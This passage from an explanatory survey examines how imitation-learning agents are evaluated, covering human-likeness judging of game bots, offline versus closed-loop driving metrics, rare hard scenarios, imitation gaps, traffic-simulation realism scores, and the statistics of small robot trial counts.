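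Sixty employees of the researchers' company served as judges, with 30 in each of two studies. Each judge watched ten pairs of videos side by side and decided which video in each pair was more likely to show a human. Six pairs showed a person and a program, and four showed the two programs. The judges also explained each choice and rated their certainty.

The judges picked the real person 84% of the time against the hybrid program and 77% against the symbolic one. The majority of judges was right for every pair that included a person. Judges agreed much less when they compared the two programs. They preferred the hybrid program 78% of the time in one study and 62% in the other, and individual judges varied widely. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the other videos judges have seen may affect their choice.

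Classifiers can stand in for human judges, as the discriminator does in SAIL. Devlin and colleagues' best classifiers distinguished people from programs 85% of the time, but they did poorly at predicting which of the two programs people would find more human. A developer needs that comparison to improve a program. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022), however, used an automatic measure that compares distributions of behaviour, and it ranked the hybrid program above the symbolic one, as the judges had.

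In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) built a program that people found more convincing. They gave the hybrid program finer control over turning and penalised it for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly. All three programs reached the goal in about 12 seconds, so differences in skill could not explain how human they seemed. Online workers judged six pairs of videos each, with 50 workers for each older program and 92 for the new one. The median judge identified the person in 83% of pairs against each older program, but in only 50% against the new one, which is no better than guessing.

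The 95% interval for that last figure runs from 50% to 50%, which looks more precise than it is. Each judge saw only six pairs, so each score is a multiple of one-sixth, and the median can stay at exactly 50% even if judges do slightly better than chance on average.

Judges usually need some visible clue, and Milani and colleagues studied which clues they used. Two researchers sorted the judges' written explanations into categories such as smooth movement, purposeful movement and avoiding collisions. The researchers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84 on a first sample and 0.78 on a later one, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. These figures measure how consistently the researchers sorted the explanations, not how often the judges agreed about the videos.

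None of these programs learned from human demonstrations. The one that fooled the judges did so because its designers had removed the habits that looked mechanical. Such a test therefore measures whether behaviour fits people's idea of a human player, not whether it matches a particular expert.

What people notice also depends on the task. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged how human-like a robot's handwriting was. On a five-point scale, they rated the position of the strokes as the biggest influence on their judgements (3.71) and speed as the smallest (2.81). They agreed more strongly that they preferred human-like behaviour (3.76) than that it made them trust the robot (3.24). Designers who want people to trust a robot should therefore ask about trust separately.

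### When is a difference a fault?

If the aim is to resemble the expert, even an action better than the expert's can be a fault. A practice opponent meant to play like a beginner should sometimes blunder. Researchers likewise score simulated cars for realism, because real drivers aren't perfect. But the imitator shouldn't have to match the expert more closely than the expert matches their own behaviour on another day. Sogliuzzo and colleagues compared two sets of games by the same player, which gives a baseline of this kind.

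If the aim is to accomplish a task, the effects of a difference matter more than its size. Imitator B's route is a harmless alternative if both routes are equally safe and quick. GR00T's frequent self-collisions are a fault, whatever its success rate. ACT's smoother movements in Pack Box could be an improvement on the demonstrators' abrupt corrections, as long as they don't make the robot fail more often.

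The hardest cases are those where nobody knows why the expert acted as they did, as with the route round the sofa. Researchers can ask the expert, look for harms that the original reward left out, and test both routes under changed conditions. Until then, it makes sense to treat an unexplained difference as a possible fault when a mistake would have serious consequences.

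## Evidence from driving and physical robots

Letting an untested imitator drive a real car is dangerous, so researchers often begin with offline scoring. They run the policy on recordings of human driving and compare its predicted steering or path with what the driver did. In closed-loop scoring, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions determine what it encounters next. A closed-loop score is a kind of return, whereas an offline score measures agreement with the driver in situations the driver encountered.

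### Does predicting the driver predict the driving?

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 behaviour-cloned policies in the driving simulator CARLA and tested them at several stages of training. The policies set only the steering angle, while the expert program supplied the throttle and brake. Each policy attempted 25 trips in a town and weather that were not in its training data.

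The correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included deliberate disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they included footage from two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right. Both changes add views like those from a car that has drifted off course, where small errors can compound. Codevilla and colleagues excluded the half of the policies with the worst offline scores, which usually lowers a correlation, so the correlation across all policies may have been stronger.

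Two of their policies had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief, large error at a turn hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

Even a policy that can't see the road can get a good offline score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, in which a small network that received only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best offline scores. *LaWanle* (2026) explains that these scores reward a policy for extending the car's current motion.

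Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar returned to the question in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), using 82 variants of a newer driving model and longer CARLA routes. Their closed-loop score also deducted points for collisions and other infractions. One of the better offline measures from 2018 checks whether the policy and the driver steer in the same direction (left, right or straight ahead). Its correlation with closed-loop performance was 0.65 in the earlier study and 0.22 in this one.

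Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in scenes where the policy was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its predictions varied. They also optimised how they combined several kinds of error, so 0.69 may be too high if they tuned and tested the combination on the same 82 variants.

### Newer offline scores

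The benchmark NAVSIM scores a planned path by its likely consequences instead of its distance from the driver's path. It simulates the next four seconds and computes

$$\text{score}=N\cdot D\cdot\frac{5T+2C+5E}{12},$$

where $N$ is the score for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, $D$ for staying on the drivable area, $T$ for keeping a safe time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $E$ for progress. A path that leaves the road has $D=0$ and scores nothing, however comfortable it is.

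Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, extended this idea to test whether a policy can recover from its own deviations:

1. The policy plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene and receives a score $s_1$.
2. It then plans from several nearby positions that the driver never occupied, with camera images that the researchers generated in advance. Position $x_i$ gives a score $s_{2,i}$.
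3. Positions close to $\hat x$, the end of the first planned path, count most towards the final score.

The final score is

$$s=s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i s_{2,i}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-\hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A policy that scores 0.9 from the recorded scene but only 0.4 near the place it would reach gets about 0.36.

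Wang and colleagues collected published results for methods evaluated on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The table compares the studies, ignoring the signs of the correlations.

| Study | Policies compared | Offline score | Correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | 45, at several stages | Squared steering error | 0.39 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Left, right or straight | 0.22 |
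| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Error weighted by uncertainty | 0.69 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | Distance from the driver's path | Almost none |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | Consequences, one stage | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | Consequences, two stages | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Distance from the driver's path | 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | NAVSIM score | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.36 for distance from the driver's path, but the rank correlation calculated from their table is about 0.14. With seven methods, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

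The newer scores clearly do better than distance, though the highest correlations should be read with some caution. With only eight methods, a rough 95% interval for the 0.90 correlation runs from 0.55 to 0.98. Cao and colleagues' 83 planners included very simple ones, such as rules for driving at constant speed, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get. The planners in this comparison received exact positions and maps from the simulator, so the 0.89 correlation doesn't show whether the generated camera images are realistic enough.

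Some methods can be in the wrong order even when the correlation is 0.90. SafeDrive came third of eight methods in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, but two of the four methods that beat SafeDrive in Bench2Drive had made less progress than it did in NAVSIM. Wang and colleagues also used a Bench2Drive protocol that scores slow driving separately, so the drop remains largely unexplained.

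Offline scores may be more reliable for comparing versions of one design. In Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), prediction error and closed-loop failures both fell steadily as models of the same design received more computing power. The paper counts a drive as a failure if the policy causes a collision or travels much further or less far than the human driver did. This definition partly measures resemblance to the driver, which probably makes failures easier to predict from an offline score. Offline scores can still misrank different designs, as in *DriveE2E* (2025), where the model with the lowest distance error did not drive best.

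### Closed-loop scores have gaps too

Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A policy scores 60 if it completes the route but hits one vehicle ($100\times0.6=60$), or if it stops safely after 60% of the route. A developer can't tell from the average score which of these happened.

Other rules hide smaller differences. In the driving challenge that *Lao Siji* (2026) describes, a car gets full marks once it covers 80% of the distance in the recording, provided it stays on its route and causes no collision. An imitator that is always a fifth slower than its expert can therefore score perfectly. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether the comfort thresholds that several benchmarks share still measure what they should in Bench2Drive.

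### Averages over mostly easy driving

Most driving is uneventful, so average performance is a poor measure of how a planner handles emergencies. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) studied this with more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to have a collision or near miss if it drove the same segment. The researchers used these estimates to select the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of segments. Difficulty for that planner is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for how rare and dangerous a segment is.

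They then let policies drive the segments in simulation and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. The last column gives the distance covered as a share of the human driver's distance.

| Method | Training segments | Failures, all segments | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, hardest 1% | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | All | 4.35% | 6.72% | 9.74% | 99% |
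| Adversarial imitation | All | 2.48% | 4.22% | 7.28% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | Hardest 10% | 3.64% | 3.45% | 5.79% | 98% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | Hardest 10% | 2.81% | 2.01% | 2.59% | 88% |

Compared with the human driver on distance alone, the first clone seems almost perfect. Its failure rate is 9.74% in the hardest 1% of segments, more than double its 4.35% average across all segments, but that 1% contributes only about $0.01\times9.74\approx0.1$ percentage points to the average. If the clone failed twice as often in the hardest segments, its average would rise to only about 4.45%. That increase would go unnoticed because it is smaller than the variation between repeated training runs, whose averages had a standard deviation of 0.27 points.

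The average can also favour a policy that does badly in the hardest cases. Adversarial imitation had the lowest failure rate over all segments, but in the hardest 1% it failed nearly three times as often as the policy that combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The combined policy received a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. However, it covered only 88% of the human driver's distance, so which policy is better depends on how bad a collision is compared with a delay.

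Some of the failures came from the simulator, in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and couldn't brake for a car that wasn't where the human driver had been. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and attributed 15 to this, compared with 6 of 40 for adversarial imitation. The combined policy may therefore be safer than its failure rate suggests.

### When the driver knows more than the car

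A self-driving car may lack information that its expert used, such as the sound of a horn. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting difficulty the imitation gap.

In the first experiment, set in a maze, the expert always knew where the goal was and walked straight to it, while the imitator could see the goal only when close. The imitator's best strategy was to explore, but the expert never demonstrated exploration, so a cloned policy never learned it. A clone learned to search well when its expert had the same limited view.

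For driving, the researchers used human recordings and restricted what the imitator could perceive. Some policies saw only objects within four metres, and others received noisy positions or lost sight of vehicles at random. They trained each imitator by cloning alone and by cloning with a small penalty for collisions and leaving the road. These are the percentages of drives with at least one such event:

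| What the imitator perceives | Collisions, cloning alone | Collisions, with penalty | Off road, cloning alone | Off road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Within 6 metres | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Within 4 metres | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |

The maze is more convincing evidence than the driving experiment, where cutting the view to four metres raised the clone's collision rate by only two percentage points and slightly lowered its off-road rate. Even with every recorded object available, the clone collided in 22% of drives, so it had other problems as well. The penalty's benefit doesn't isolate the cause either, because the penalty could also correct ordinary imitation mistakes.

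In one case, where the policy had a narrow, cone-shaped view of four metres, the penalty reduced the share of time steps spent in collision from 5.7% to 3.7%, while the policy's path moved further from the human driver's. A car that sees less than its expert may have to drive differently to avoid collisions.

### Scoring simulated traffic for realism

Replayed traffic can't react, so simulators need artificial road users that can. Each entry in Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge receives a map and one second of recorded movement, and must produce 32 versions of what everyone in the scene does next. The goal is realism, which *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines as matching the full distribution of human behaviour.

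*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains the scoring. For each feature, such as speed, the evaluator estimates a distribution from the 32 versions and calculates how probable the recorded future is under it. The features cover movement, interaction with others and position on the road. A weighted average gives a score between 0 and 1. SUMO, a simulator that relies on explicit traffic models, scored 0.653 in the 2024 edition, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

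Counting matching actions would favour an entry that always chose the most common action, as with the chess openings. Using probabilities avoids this. Suppose 70% of drivers give way at a junction. An entry that reproduces the true proportions has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.61, where lower is better, while an entry that gives way in 31 of its 32 versions has 1.06.

The score is an incomplete measure of fidelity because it treats features separately. An entry with realistic speeds and realistic gaps between cars could score well even if it combined high speeds with small gaps too often. The challenge also scores only selected road users, so the study that explains the scoring adds rates of collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations for every road user that moves.

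### The same robot after the lab moved around

Nobody can recreate exactly the same conditions for every trial on a physical robot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a behaviour-cloned policy that folds shirts, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, the policy failed all eight further attempts from the same arrangements. If the reorganisation had made no difference and the 13 successes had fallen at random among the 28 attempts, the chance of the last eight all failing would be about 1 in 480.

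Matching the arrangements made it possible to detect the change, but not its cause. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend lining up the objects with an overlaid photograph and alternating between policies within one session. The person judging the attempts shouldn't know which policy is running. As in ParcelStow, the expert should face the same conditions as the policy, so a human operator would also need retesting after the reorganisation.

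Careful trials can also show that policies with similar scores fail for different reasons. Two policies each tried 20 times to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded 13 times and the second 14. Six of the first policy's seven failures involved missing or dropping the bar. The second policy picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

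### Ten successes out of ten

If a policy succeeds in all $n$ of its trials, the Wilson interval introduced earlier has a simple lower limit. Setting $\hat p=1$ makes the square root equal to $z/(2n)$, the terms in $z^2/(2n)$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}=\frac{n}{n+3.84}$$

for 95% confidence. Ten successes in ten give a lower limit of $10/13.84$, or about 72%, and 100 in 100 give about 96%. Raising the limit to 99% takes about 380 successes without a single failure.

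Equal scores over a few trials are weak evidence of equal performance. If a human operator and an imitator both succeed in ten out of ten trials, the operator's true success rate might still be 99% and the imitator's 80%. An imitator with an 80% success rate has an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten trials ($0.8^{10}\approx0.11$).

These calculations assume that every trial is independent and that conditions stay the same, and the shirt-folding robot shows how easily they change.

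### From simulated scores to real ones

Simulators can run thousands of trials, but their scores are useful only if they predict real performance. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes several ways to check this, including the difference between simulated and real success rates and a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences over all policies.

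Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 30% of real trials, and in 50%, 60% and 20% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.91, but the simulator underestimates every success rate and ranks the second policy above the first. Those two policies' real success rates differ by 10 points, so the largest ranking violations for the three policies are 10, 10 and 0 points, an average of 6.7. The underestimates wouldn't matter much for ranking the policies, but they would matter for comparing a simulated imitator with a person who operated the real robot.

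*Sim2Val* (2025) compares simulation with road tests of a driving policy. Each simulation replays two seconds of a recorded event, and then the policy drives for eight simulated seconds. The paper reports a high correlation between simulated and road results for measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane. This correlation is across events for one policy, so it doesn't show that the simulator would rank several policies correctly.

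Such a correlation is still useful, because simulations can make estimates from a small number of road tests more precise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the simulation and road scores, adding plentiful simulations multiplies the variance of the estimated road score by $1-\rho^2$. In *Sim2Val*'s experiments with nuPlan, a driving simulator, a set of simpler measures had a squared correlation of 0.57 with the overall score for scenes at intersections. At that level, each measurement of the overall score gives as much precision as about $1/(1-0.57)\approx2.3$ measurements without the extra data.

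A simulator can also reproduce the result of a manoeuvre while getting the physics wrong. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a real car and its simulated version made the same rotation, but the simulator's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value and its peak roll was about a tenth of the real value. The controller may not have been an imitator, but the problem would affect a simulated test of any driving policy.

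Aich and colleagues checked their offline scores on small physical vehicles. In short tests with traffic lights and moving toys as obstacles, the uncertainty-weighted error predicted performance best. On longer routes through a pedestrian plaza, plain action error was a better predictor of the overall driving score. The offline measure that works best in a simulator may therefore not work best on physical vehicles.

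### Developer trials and everyday use

Researchers or developers ran all the road tests in *Sim2Val* and the robot trials by Kress-Gazit, Aich and their colleagues. In deployment, customers decide where and when to use a system, the manufacturer may update it, and people may step in before a mistake becomes an accident. A success rate from a trial doesn't measure how the system performs under these conditions.

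*Lao Siji* includes a simulation test of openpilot, a deployed driver-assistance system. The researchers ran the released model on several closed-loop benchmarks without changing its weights. The model has no input for a route, so they gave it the benchmark's navigation commands as turn requests. A low score could reflect this workaround as well as poor driving, and the scores don't measure how the model performed on customers' roads.

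Comparing a service record with an earlier test requires the same software version and definition of failure, a count of human interventions, and information about the mix of conditions. Lu and colleagues' results show why the mix matters. If segments like the hardest 1% made up 20% of a service's driving, the first clone's failure rate would rise from 4.35% to about 5.4% without any change in the policy. The trials by Kress-Gazit, Aich and their colleagues don't include this kind of comparison, so they can't show how well an imitator's test score predicts its performance in everyday use.
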